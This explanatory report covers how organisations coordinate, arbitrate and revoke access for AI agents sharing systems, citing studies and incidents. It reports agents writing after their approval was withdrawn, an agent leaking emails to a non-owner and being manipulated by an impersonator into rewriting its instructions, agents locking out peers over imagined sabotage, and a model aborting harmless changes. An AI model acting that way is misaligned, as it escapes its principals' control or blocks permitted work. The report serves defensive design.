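The coordinator grants roles according to a policy for the session, so an agent can't appoint itself arbiter. The freeze applies to the resource itself, so an agent can't avoid it by leaving its declared intent out of a request. A new plan that lies wholly within the frozen area is rejected at once, and one that partly overlaps it gets a warning.

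MPAC has one mode in which agents make changes and report them afterwards, and another in which they wait for the coordinator's authorisation. Qian and colleagues recommend the second mode between organisations. It is safer because a freeze can't undo changes agents have already made.

In the demonstration with Alice and Bob, Alice's agent wanted to fix a security bug, and Bob's wanted to reorganise the same files. Both agents, consulted separately, said the security fix should go first. Bob's agent then submitted work based on the old files. The coordinator rejected it, and Bob's agent redid the work on top of Alice's changes. In another demonstration, two agents disputed a conflict and escalated it to a third AI agent for arbitration. Neither demonstration tested how well a person would decide.

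The researchers also timed three agents reviewing a code change that affected three connected modules. In the comparison run, the agents worked one after another and dealt with conflicts afterwards.

| Measure | One after another | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total elapsed time | 131.76 seconds | 27.38 seconds |
| Time the agents spent deciding, added together | 63.11 seconds | 57.13 seconds |
| Waiting and rework, added together | 68.65 seconds | 3.02 seconds |

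The job finished 4.8 times as fast, but Qian and colleagues ran each version only once. Much of the gain comes from working in parallel. Even with no waiting or rework, three agents taking turns would have needed about 63 seconds. A better comparison would have been three agents working in parallel without MPAC, including the time to repair any clashes. The agents exchanged their positions without a person involved, so the 27 seconds include no wait for a human arbiter. A 24-minute queue would be many times longer than the time saved.

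Between organisations, the bigger difficulty is who runs the coordinator. The coordinator determines the order of messages and which rulings count, so a dishonest operator could favour its own agents. Qian and colleagues assume an honest coordinator and acknowledge gaps in verifying signatures and establishing trust between organisations. If the coordinator fails, agents must stop making changes until it is running again. Two companies that don't fully trust each other should have a neutral party run the coordinator, and each should keep its own copy of the log.

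The coordinator also has only agents' declarations to work from. If A lists the orders table and B lists the database server, the coordinator may miss the overlap unless someone has recorded that the table is on that server.

### Agreeing on an arbiter in advance

MPAC provides a role for an arbiter but doesn't choose one. Organisations should choose one before a conflict, when none of them knows which side it will be on. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a way to do this for paid transactions between agents. It is an individual internet draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, and its first version covers only dealings between US businesses.

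Before deploying an agent, its principal signs a document that names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The principal can replace the document later, but not for transactions already under way. When a dispute arises, software selects arbitrators at random from the pool, using a method that either side can check. A panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to decide disputes worth up to $1,000, and a human panel has 24 hours for larger ones.

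Agents can flag a problem, but only a principal or its authorised delegate can file a dispute, and they must pay a fee of 10% of the transaction's value, within set limits. This keeps agents from filing excessive claims against a rival, although Stone acknowledges that a wealthy company could still do so and proposes a limit on filings. The arbitrators need to be independent, but SwarmSync would choose the pool, and a customer in dispute with one of SwarmSync's business partners might reasonably object.

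A four-hour wait is reasonable for a refund but far too long for a database restart. An agreement about shared systems should therefore provide for an interim decision within minutes and a final one later. The simplest arrangement is for the organisation that owns the resource to make the interim decision, under limits that both sides have accepted. If a supplier's agent and a customer's agent clash over the customer's database, the customer's on-call engineer decides which agent waits. The outside arbiter can later decide who pays for the delay. The agreement should name the engineer, the arbiter and a substitute for each, and both organisations' enforcement layers should carry out the interim decision.

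The agreement should also be consistent about what happens when the arbiter doesn't answer. Stone's draft contains a table in which a missed deadline leads to a refund for the buyer. Elsewhere, Stone recommends keeping the money on hold and assigning new arbitrators, so that nobody can win by disabling the arbitrators. The second rule is better, but a company that programmed its agents from the table would expect the first.

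### Überlingen and whose order prevails

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. Each carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects a possible collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the times:

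- At 21:34:49, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend.
- At 21:34:56, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- At 21:35:19, the Boeing's crew reported that they were following TCAS, but the controller didn't notice the message.
- At 21:35:32, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. A Tupolev copilot twice pointed out the TCAS order to climb, without effect.

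The danger was already known, because in January 2001 two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had missed each other by about 35 feet after a controller's order contradicted TCAS. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* reports that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, while the international rules didn't address such conflicts. Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous.

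That recommendation rightly put a machine's order above a person's. TCAS gave both crews coordinated orders at the same moment, while the controller had spoken to only one crew and didn't know what TCAS had told either of them. A rule that people always overrule software would have been wrong here.

A manager who tells only agent B to restart the server is in much the same position as that controller, because the enforcement layer may have just signaled to agent A that it can safely continue. The policy should state that the enforcement layer's hold overrides any instruction to a single agent. Only the named arbiter can lift the hold, and must do so through the enforcement layer, which then notifies both agents. Both teams' manuals and the agents' standing instructions must include this rule.

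The arbiter also needs to see what the software has already ordered. The BFU recommended sending TCAS orders to controllers automatically, because a crew's radio report can arrive late or go unheard. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a warning and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. An escalation procedure needs a second way to reach the arbiter and a second person who can take over.

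## How access is revoked and who has the right to do it

When an arbiter decides that an agent should lose some or all of its access, someone must have the right to revoke it, and the revocation must reach every service the agent uses. It is often slow to reach them, so an agent can keep working for most of an hour on a permission that its principal has already revoked.

### Who may withdraw a permission

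Usually, whoever granted a permission may withdraw it, and so may anyone above them in the delegation chain. The owner of a resource may also refuse any request to use it, whatever permissions the requester holds.

Suppose the company's data office owns the orders table and lets the payments team read it, write to it and change its structure. The team passes all three rights to agent A for the migration. A then starts a helper agent to check the converted rows and gives it the right to read them. The chain of grants runs from the data office to the payments team, to A, and then to the helper.

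| Link cut | Who may cut it | Permissions that fall |
|---|---|---|
| Data office to payments team | Data office | All rights of the team, A and the helper |
| Payments team to A | Payments team or data office | All of A's rights and the helper's right to read |
| A to helper | A, payments team or data office | The helper's right to read |

Software doesn't always remove dependent permissions automatically when a permission is revoked. SQL, the standard database language, lets the person revoking a permission either remove everything that depends on it or have the command fail if anything does. When an agent is compromised, a policy should require the removal of all dependent permissions, because an attacker could otherwise keep access through a helper agent.

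The same rule can cause problems when staff change. If an engineer had granted A's rights personally, closing that engineer's account could stop the migration, so grants should come from a team. An agent may also hold the same right from two sources. If the reporting team had separately let the helper read the table, revoking the access it got from A would leave that grant in place. The data office could withdraw both grants or block the helper's access at the table itself.

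An owner's refusal covers only what the owner controls. The data office can deny agent A access to the orders table, but it can't revoke A's access to the payments team's mailbox. Agent B has administrator rights on the server but isn't part of this chain, so it has no right under the rule to revoke A's access. Whether there should be exceptions is a separate dispute.

### Checking who is asking

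The system also has to identify who is asking for a revocation. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, defines an agent's owner as the person who administers it and may revoke its permissions. In the paper's two-week test in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had email, chat and command-line access, and the agents often obeyed people who were not their owners.

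An agent named Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another researcher, upset that Ash had named lab members in a public post, demanded that it leave the chat server. Ash agreed and stopped answering users who weren't involved in the dispute, although only an administrator could remove it. It agreed to stay as soon as its owner stepped in. Verifying names would not have prevented this, because Ash treated the researcher's demand as binding even though the researcher had no authority and hadn't pretended to be the owner.

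The same study reported the attack that Perez describes, in which a stranger copied the owner's display name. Ash first refused because the stranger's permanent user ID didn't match the owner's. The stranger then succeeded by opening a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. The stranger also had Ash rewrite the files that held its instructions.

A revocation request, like a pause request, should therefore be signed and sent to the enforcement layer, which can also check the sender's place in the delegation chain. The record of that chain must be stored where the agent can't edit it. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not measure how often they occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to its agents, but an agent on a shared system will often receive messages from people other than its owner.

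### Credentials that several agents share

Cutting one link works only if each agent has its own credential. Suppose agent A shares a key with a billing agent and an engineer's nightly script. Revoking the key to stop A also stops the other two. The database can't tell the three apart by the key, so its logs may not show which one caused the problem.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people now commonly share their own credentials with agents. It recommends that each agent have a separate identifier, credential and set of rights, tied to the person or system operating it. If an agent runs on a laptop under an employee's account, blocking the account also locks out the employee, which is the same problem a shared key creates.

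If twelve programs share a key and an engineer needs ten minutes to give each a new one, replacing the key takes two hours. Revoking the old key first causes an outage, but revoking it last leaves the agent with access for those two hours. Pausing the agent in the meantime helps, unless it has passed the key to another program.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many services accept signed tokens. The signature shows who issued a token and that nobody has altered it, so a service can check it without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but it also means that the service may never learn of a revocation:

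1. At 14:00, the company's login server issues A a token that is valid for 60 minutes.
2. At 14:05, the payments team revokes the token, and the login server records this.
3. At 14:06, A sends its next batch. The service in front of the database checks the signature and the expiry time, finds both in order and accepts the batch.
4. The service goes on accepting the token until 15:00, 55 minutes after the revocation.

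A's migration ends at 14:40, so the revocation would not have stopped a single batch.

| Method | Delay after revocation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check alone | 55 minutes | The service never learns of the revocation |
| Tokens that last 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Each agent needs 12 tokens an hour and stops if the login server fails |
| A list of revoked tokens, downloaded every 10 minutes | Up to 10 minutes | The list goes out of date if a download fails |
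| A notice that the login server sends to each service | Usually seconds | If the notice is lost, the token works for the full 55 minutes |
| A check as part of each write | Almost none | Every write depends on the approval service |

Short-lived tokens work well with revocation notices because a notice normally takes effect within seconds, and the token soon expires if the notice gets lost. Short lifetimes also limit how long a stolen token can be used. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and that organisations often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Checking access with every write adds a dependency, but it is worthwhile for payments, deletions and changes to a table's structure.

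Revoking a token may not end a session that is already open. Many databases check a password only when a connection starts, so someone also has to close the connection. An agent may also have sessions with several services that use different protocols. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a shared layer that would track these sessions and revoke access to all of them consistently. Without such a layer, an organisation needs a list of every credential and open session each agent has.

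### Checking authority at the moment of a write

Even if the check comes right before the write, the payments team might withdraw A's approval between the two, just as a lease might expire then. The check and the write therefore have to be a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization and compares it with weaker checks. Checking only that the resource hadn't changed let through every write whose approval had been withdrawn, because withdrawing an approval doesn't alter the resource. Asking the approval service again caught approvals already withdrawn, but missed any withdrawn between the service's answer and the write.

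A single step is harder to arrange when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. The approval service can then issue a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact change, which the database uses up as it writes. A reservation can remain valid after a revocation, but only until it expires, and its lifetime can be very short. In tests with 16 programs writing to separate targets, a lifetime of 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.69% of writes. The whole procedure typically took about 50 milliseconds, which comes to about two seconds for A's 40 batches.

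The approval must also cover the exact change. Suppose the data office approves a migration for version 7 of a table and never withdraws the approval. After the table moves to version 8, the office approves a new plan for that version, then withdraws the new approval. A service that checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval names version 8 will find that both are true, even though no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro constructed this kind of case rather than finding it in a real product.

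Simpler faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for the agent programs Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the program did something the user's approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. The vendors have fixed all 17. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

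### What agents do when their authority changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Each of 18 tasks required a lasting change to a service, and the agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status. Nothing blocked unauthorised writes in these runs.

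The table shows how often each agent completed its task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
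| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The results with no signal overstate how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of their tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed it, but Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Sonnet each still went ahead in 8 to 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

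A notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. Qwen failed 15 times, and in 12 of those runs it had sent its write before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when agents checked it, which GPT did after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none.

The enforcement layer should therefore tell an agent when withdrawing one of its permissions. But if an attacker may control the agent, the layer should cut off access before giving notice, since the notice would warn the attacker.

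Models can also be too willing to stop. In a simpler test, the models saw an explicit warning that a pending change was no longer valid and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 such changes. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless changes.

A notice can't help if the agent has no chance to react. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can hold an action until a person approves it. In one experiment, the situation changed during the hold, so the approval no longer covered the action. LangChain didn't check again before acting, and all 28 writes went through. A more careful model would have made no difference, because the model never got a turn between the change and the write.

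When a service checks whether an agent still has approval, the agent can respond sensibly to a refusal. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix software bugs and publish the result, then silently withdrew approval for the live system. Without a check at the moment of publication, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, so a report based on test results would have shown 12 successes. With the check, nothing reached the live system. The agents published to a separately approved test system in 11 runs and stopped in one. Their instructions had named that alternative, but a refusal message could also tell an agent what it may still do.

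### Narrowing, suspending and revoking

Revocation is often more than a situation needs. The alternatives are suspension and narrowing, which removes only the rights that cause trouble.

| Response | Effect on agent A | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | A can't delete the old columns but goes on filling the new ones | One right is the problem and the rest of the work is sound |
| Suspension | A can't use the table until 14:30 unless the arbiter decides sooner | Nobody yet knows what went wrong |
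| Revocation | A's credential stops working, and A needs a new grant to return | An attacker controls A, or its principal no longer wants it there |

An honest conflict needs none of these, because a pause is enough.

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, favours a similar scale. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports two examples from ServiceNow vice president Bhakti Pitre. An agent that stops producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. An agent allowed to give 10% discounts that starts giving 100% after an attacker slips it instructions needs someone to "pull the plug". Narrowing that agent's permissions would be too weak. The checkout software should reject any discount above 10%, but the attacker would still control the agent and could misuse its other permissions.

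People overreact too. Shapira and colleagues describe an owner who saw two agents replying to each other, mistook it for an endless loop and shut one down in a panic. A user had been prompting them every few messages. Suspending both agents would have stopped the exchange and given the owner time to find that out.

An agent keeps running after its permissions are suspended and may look for another way to finish its task. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more rights. The enforcement layer should therefore usually pause an agent when it suspends that agent's permissions.

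The policy should set the main responses in advance, because choosing one during an incident is difficult. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). It recommends written responses to defined scenarios, software that enforces them automatically, and a quick way to block, contain or terminate an agent. For the orders table, one rule might suspend any agent that tries to delete a column without approval. Another might revoke the credentials of any agent that starts copying customer data to an unknown address, and of every helper below it.

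### Standards for agent identity

Much of the technology for this already exists. NIST recommends building on established identity standards and points to newer ones that add to them.

| Standard | What it does | How it helps with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program a limited token, so it doesn't need the user's password | Revoking the token leaves the user's account working |
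| SPIFFE | Gives each running program its own identity | An administrator can cut off one agent alone |
| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Carry details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents | A service can see whose grant a request depends on |
| AuthZEN | Gives services a common way to ask an outside policy system for a decision | A service can ask before each sensitive write |

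The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains widely used login standards, also has a standard for notices of revocation, called the Shared Signals Framework. Organisations have not necessarily implemented it. A community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that users and agents expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are still maturing.

NIST has not yet produced a practical guide for agents. In February, Booth and colleagues listed revoking agents' keys among their open questions, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* says their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and will review further feedback as it arrives, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Policy writers can meanwhile use the general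 guidelines on protecting access tokens that NIST (2026) finalised in September.

The planned project will also exclude external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Disputes between separate principals may involve such agents. Companies whose agents share a system will have to agree for themselves who may order a revocation and how quickly the other side's services must act on it.

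## Whether one agent may revoke another's access

Under the delegation-chain rule, agent B can't revoke agent A's access to the orders table. The argument for an emergency exception is that if an attacker takes over A and B is the first to notice, the rule seems to require B to do nothing while the attacker copies customer data.

### The case for peer revocation

An attack can move faster than people can respond. A dispute can easily wait 24 minutes for a person. An attacker copying 50 megabytes per second would take 72 gigabytes in that time. If another agent revoked the compromised agent's access after two seconds, the attacker would get only 100 megabytes.

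This is a good reason to let software act before a person does, but the software doesn't have to be another agent with its own task. An enforcement layer that applies a rule the principals wrote in advance is just as fast.

A stronger argument is that a peer may see the harm first. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) discusses wireless networks of small devices, or nodes, that organise themselves with little or no central control. If node A accuses node B of sending inconsistent reports of its location and B denies it, a trusted base station can tell only that one of them is misbehaving. The same problem could arise if one AI agent sent another a malicious instruction through a channel that nobody logs.

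An agent that is alone in noticing a threat may also fail to persuade its peers. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. An agent should therefore be able to report a threat directly to the enforcement layer without first persuading its peers.

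The last argument for peer revocation is that a compromised agent keeps its access if the central revocation service is down. Tokens that expire after five minutes solve most of this problem, although a long outage then stops uncompromised agents too. Peer revocation would still help if nobody with authority could be reached, only a peer had the evidence, and five minutes was too long to wait.

### The case against

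An agent that revokes a rival's access is deciding a dispute in which it has a stake. When agent B's upgrade has to wait for agent A's migration, B benefits from concluding that A is compromised. The agents in Anthropic's language-migration experiment mistook a good-faith conflict for sabotage, and some locked the others out. Allowing only uninvolved agents to revoke access would remove the incentive, but they have usually seen less of what happened.

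False accusations are another risk. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, includes a transcript in which an agent infected with the idea of AI supremacy declares another agent a "Hostile Artifact" and calls for joint action with a third agent to lock down the shared code. In another message, an agent treats a peer's silence as "formal non-compliance" and calls for its isolation. These are selected examples, but with peer revocation either agent could have acted on its accusation immediately.

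Agents differ in how well they see through such claims. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% at higher rates of lying, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

The accused agent might not defend itself either. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In its test cases, the agent cannot get the evidence that would clear it, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. An arbiter should therefore not treat an agent's admission of fault as proof. Requiring evidence that someone else can check would stop most false accusations, but checking takes time, and speed was the main reason for letting peers act.

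Peer revocation also encourages retaliation. If A and B can each revoke the other's access, whichever acts first wins, so both have a reason to act on slight suspicion. Sending accusations privately to an arbiter reduces this danger, provided the accused agent can't revoke anything while it waits.

The most serious objection to letting agents revoke each other's access is that an attacker who captured one agent would be able to cut off all the others. In an organisation with 10,000 agents, the attacker could take over the least protected one and use it to revoke the access of the other 9,999, including those that might have stopped the attack. Any workable form of peer revocation has to limit the damage one agent can do.

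### How many accused agents would be guilty

Even an honest and fairly accurate accuser would usually be wrong, because few agents are compromised. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are compromised, and the accuser catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent agents. It would flag about 100 innocent agents and only 9 or 10 compromised ones.

- It flags 9.5 of the 10 compromised agents on average.
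- It also flags 1% of the 9,990 innocent agents, which is about 100.
- Of the roughly 109 flagged agents, about 9% are guilty.

Permanently revoking access on this evidence would cut off about ten innocent agents for every guilty one. A short suspension is easier to defend. Suspending 100 innocent agents for half an hour each would lose 50 hours of work, which may be acceptable if it stops nine or ten attacks.

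Requiring several detectors to agree helps enormously if their errors are independent. Suppose five detectors vote and three votes are enough to flag an agent. The chance that at least three of them wrongly flag the same innocent agent is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The first term covers exactly three wrong votes, which can happen in ten combinations, and the others cover four and five. The result is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single detector.

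If the five detectors are identical and see the same evidence, they may all make the same mistake, and then the vote adds nothing. Suppose instead that only a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from something that misleads all five at once, such as an unusual but harmless way of copying files. The group then still wrongly flags at least 0.1% of innocent agents, about 100 times as many as independent detectors would.

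| Method | Innocent agents flagged | Compromised agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| Three of five, independent errors | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |
| Three of five, a tenth of false alarms shared | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Three of five, identical errors | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |

### How much AI models' errors overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

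F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two checkers accept false accusations, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate checkers always err together. If each checker accepts 1% of false accusations, both accept 0.01% of them when their errors are independent and about 0.37% when ρ is 0.36.

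The researchers measured that correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Between models from different families, it was 0.26, which would lower the figure in the example only to 0.27%. In the study itself, both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Anderson's recommendation to use monitors from a different family than the agents they watch is still sensible, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

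Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes and five are worth about 2. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

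Better models won't necessarily fix this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A majority vote of 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

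These studies used questions with fixed answers, so the overlap might be larger or smaller when agents judge whether another agent is compromised. Copies of one model will probably overlap the most. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents at once on a game project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anderson also points out that agents often share an environment, so one harmful file could affect many of them at once. The same file might compromise an agent and mislead the peers voting on that agent.

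A vote is more useful if the voters rely on different kinds of evidence. One voter could be a fixed limit on outgoing data, another a check of the delegation chain, and only the third an AI model reading the log.

### Voting and renewed approval in ad hoc networks

Security researchers studied peer revocation in the 2000s for ad hoc networks, in which wireless devices connect directly to one another. An enemy might capture a battlefield sensor, copy its secret keys and put it back to spy on the network. The other sensors had to remove it from the network, often while unable to reach anyone in charge.

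The usual proposal was a vote. In one design, each eligible neighbour holds a share of a secret and votes by revealing that share. Once enough neighbours have voted, anyone can reconstruct the secret and broadcast it, and the other nodes delete the keys they share with the accused node. Votes have to expire, because otherwise a few mistaken votes spread over years would count as much as the same number cast in one day.

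Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, list the weaknesses of voting. An attacker loses nothing by voting against honest nodes and can gather captured nodes in one place to form a local majority. It can also invent extra identities, or misbehave only in front of too few nodes to carry a vote. Extra identities are easy to create with AI agents, so each principal should have one vote, however many agents it runs.

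Moore and colleagues propose renewed approval instead. A node loses access unless it collects approvals from a set number of neighbours at regular intervals, so neighbours can remove a bad node by withholding approval. The bad node has to prove that it belongs, but it keeps its access until the current period ends. Renewal also creates constant traffic. If each of 10,000 agents needed three approvals an hour, the network would handle 30,000 approvals an hour to exclude ten compromised agents. A fault that stopped agents from sending approvals would also exclude honest agents.

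In a lighter version, each node regularly publishes a "buddy list" of neighbours it trusts, and the other nodes decide how to use it. A cautious node might avoid a neighbour as soon as one other node removes it from its list, while a more relaxed one might keep dealing with the neighbour as long as two others still trust it. This version suits AI agents best because each agent controls only its own dealings. A policy can let agent A ignore agent B's messages, provided that A tells its principal, without letting A change B's access to the server.

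### When the accuser loses its credential too

In 2006, Clulow and Moore proposed a more drastic design in which a single node can remove another at the cost of its own membership:

1. Node A sees node M misbehaving.
2. A broadcasts a signed note that names both A and M.
3. The other nodes check the signature and blacklist both.

Letting an agent revoke another's credentials by giving up its own is much faster than a vote, and it limits abuse. If ten of the 10,000 agents are compromised, they can remove only ten honest agents before they have no credentials left.

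An attacker who sacrifices a calendar bot to remove the agent that runs payments still gains, even though each side loses one agent. Clulow and Moore therefore say that nodes must have similar value, or that removing a valuable node should take several sacrifices. An attacker can also misbehave openly so that several honest nodes sacrifice themselves to remove a single bad node. Moore and colleagues reduce this risk by having each node wait a random time before acting and counting only the earliest note.

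*Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks* (Moore, 2008) adapted the idea for cars that warn one another of hazards. Self-sacrifice was temporary, and both cars could still receive warnings. Moore ran simulations with 150 cars, one of which sent false information, and measured how long a good car remained exposed to the bad one.

| Distance at which cars could detect the bad one | Voting | Self-sacrifice |
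|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 2.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 200 metres | 11.4 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| 100 metres | 25.8 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

Without exclusion, the exposure lasted 29.8 seconds. Voting hardly helped when cars could detect misbehaviour only at close range, because too few witnesses were nearby.

Self-sacrifice handled mistakes less well than voting. With a 5% chance of a false alarm for each minute that two cars interacted, cars using self-sacrifice ignored 12% of their good neighbours. Voting tolerated false-alarm rates of up to 10%, as long as the false alarms were unrelated. When attackers controlled 10% of the cars and abused self-sacrifice, cars ignored 21.2% of their good neighbours. Uncoordinated attackers could do little by voting, but a group large enough to win votes could have removed every good car it met. Moore prefers self-sacrifice for cars if false alarms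 are rare. AI agents in an honest conflict may raise false alarms often, and those alarms may be related if the agents are copies of one model. Both methods would then lose much of their advantage.

Chen, Patankar and colleagues, in *Zigzag*, make the sacrifice partial. Every node has a trust score from 0 to 1, and an accusation lowers both nodes' scores by the same amount:

loss = β × accuser's trust × accused's trust

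The accuser chooses β, between 0 and 1, to reflect the severity of the misbehaviour. If the accuser has a score of 0.8, the accused has 0.9 and β is 0.5, both lose 0.36. An accuser with a score of only 0.1 could take at most 0.09 from the same accused agent, so a minor agent couldn't disable an important one with a single accusation. When an authority reviews the case, an accuser who was right regains the lost trust with a bonus. If the accusation was wrong, only the accused regains its lost trust. This is the fairest of these designs, but it depends on an authority reviewing each case.

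### Why agents might leave the accusation to others

Removing an attacker helps everyone, but an accuser that sacrifices itself to do so bears the loss alone. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) models this as a game in which nodes take turns to abstain, vote or sacrifice themselves. It measures losses in identities, so a node loses one by sacrificing itself and less than one by voting.

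If the harm from the attacker is fixed, nodes leave the revocation to those that move later. When the harm is greater than 1, every node abstains except the last, which has to sacrifice itself. When the harm is between the cost of a vote and the cost of a sacrifice, nodes abstain until just enough remain to win the vote. In the researchers' simulation of moving cars, the later cars drove out of range before their turn, so nobody removed any attackers.

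If the harm grows with each turn, some nodes act early. Suppose there are five nodes, removal takes five votes and each vote costs 0.02. If each turn of delay costs 0.1, the first node votes, at a total cost of 0.02 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.42. If each turn costs 0.3, the first node sacrifices itself at a cost of 1, because voting would cost it 1.22 and waiting for the last node to act would cost it 1.20.

The number of votes required is also a compromise. Raya and colleagues choose the number of votes, n, to minimise n + M/n, where M is the number of attackers working together. The first term is the delay while nodes vote, and the second is the number of honest nodes the attackers could remove. With nine attackers, the best choice is three votes, which gives a total of 6, compared with 10 for either one vote or nine. The formula treats one turn of delay as equal to losing one honest node, so an organisation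 would need to set its own weights.

The researchers combined these results into a protocol that adjusted to local conditions and tested it on 303 simulated cars in Manhattan. It removed attackers about as well as self-sacrifice did and excluded fewer honest cars. The detector had to be very accurate because wrongly marking 1% of honest messages as bad could exclude many honest cars, so they used a rate of 0.01%. Exclusions were temporary until the authority that issued the keys confirmed them.

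Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues add the risk of retaliation in *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*. In one version of their game, if that risk outweighs the harm from the attack, every honest node may abstain and leave the attacker in place. They therefore have a central authority review each case later, reward correct accusers with new certificates and punish false accusers. As in Zigzag, peers decide first and an authority makes the final decision.

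### Does self-sacrifice deter an agent that can be copied?

Self-sacrifice deters false accusations only if a lost identity is hard to replace. An attacker needs effort to find and reprogram each sensor it captures, and a car has a limited supply of certified keys. But Anthropic writes that an AI agent "can be forked or repurposed at will". An attacker who could register one new agent a minute could use them to remove 1,440 others a day. Even without an attacker, if B were lost in removing A, the platform team could start a new copy of B to carry out the upgrade.

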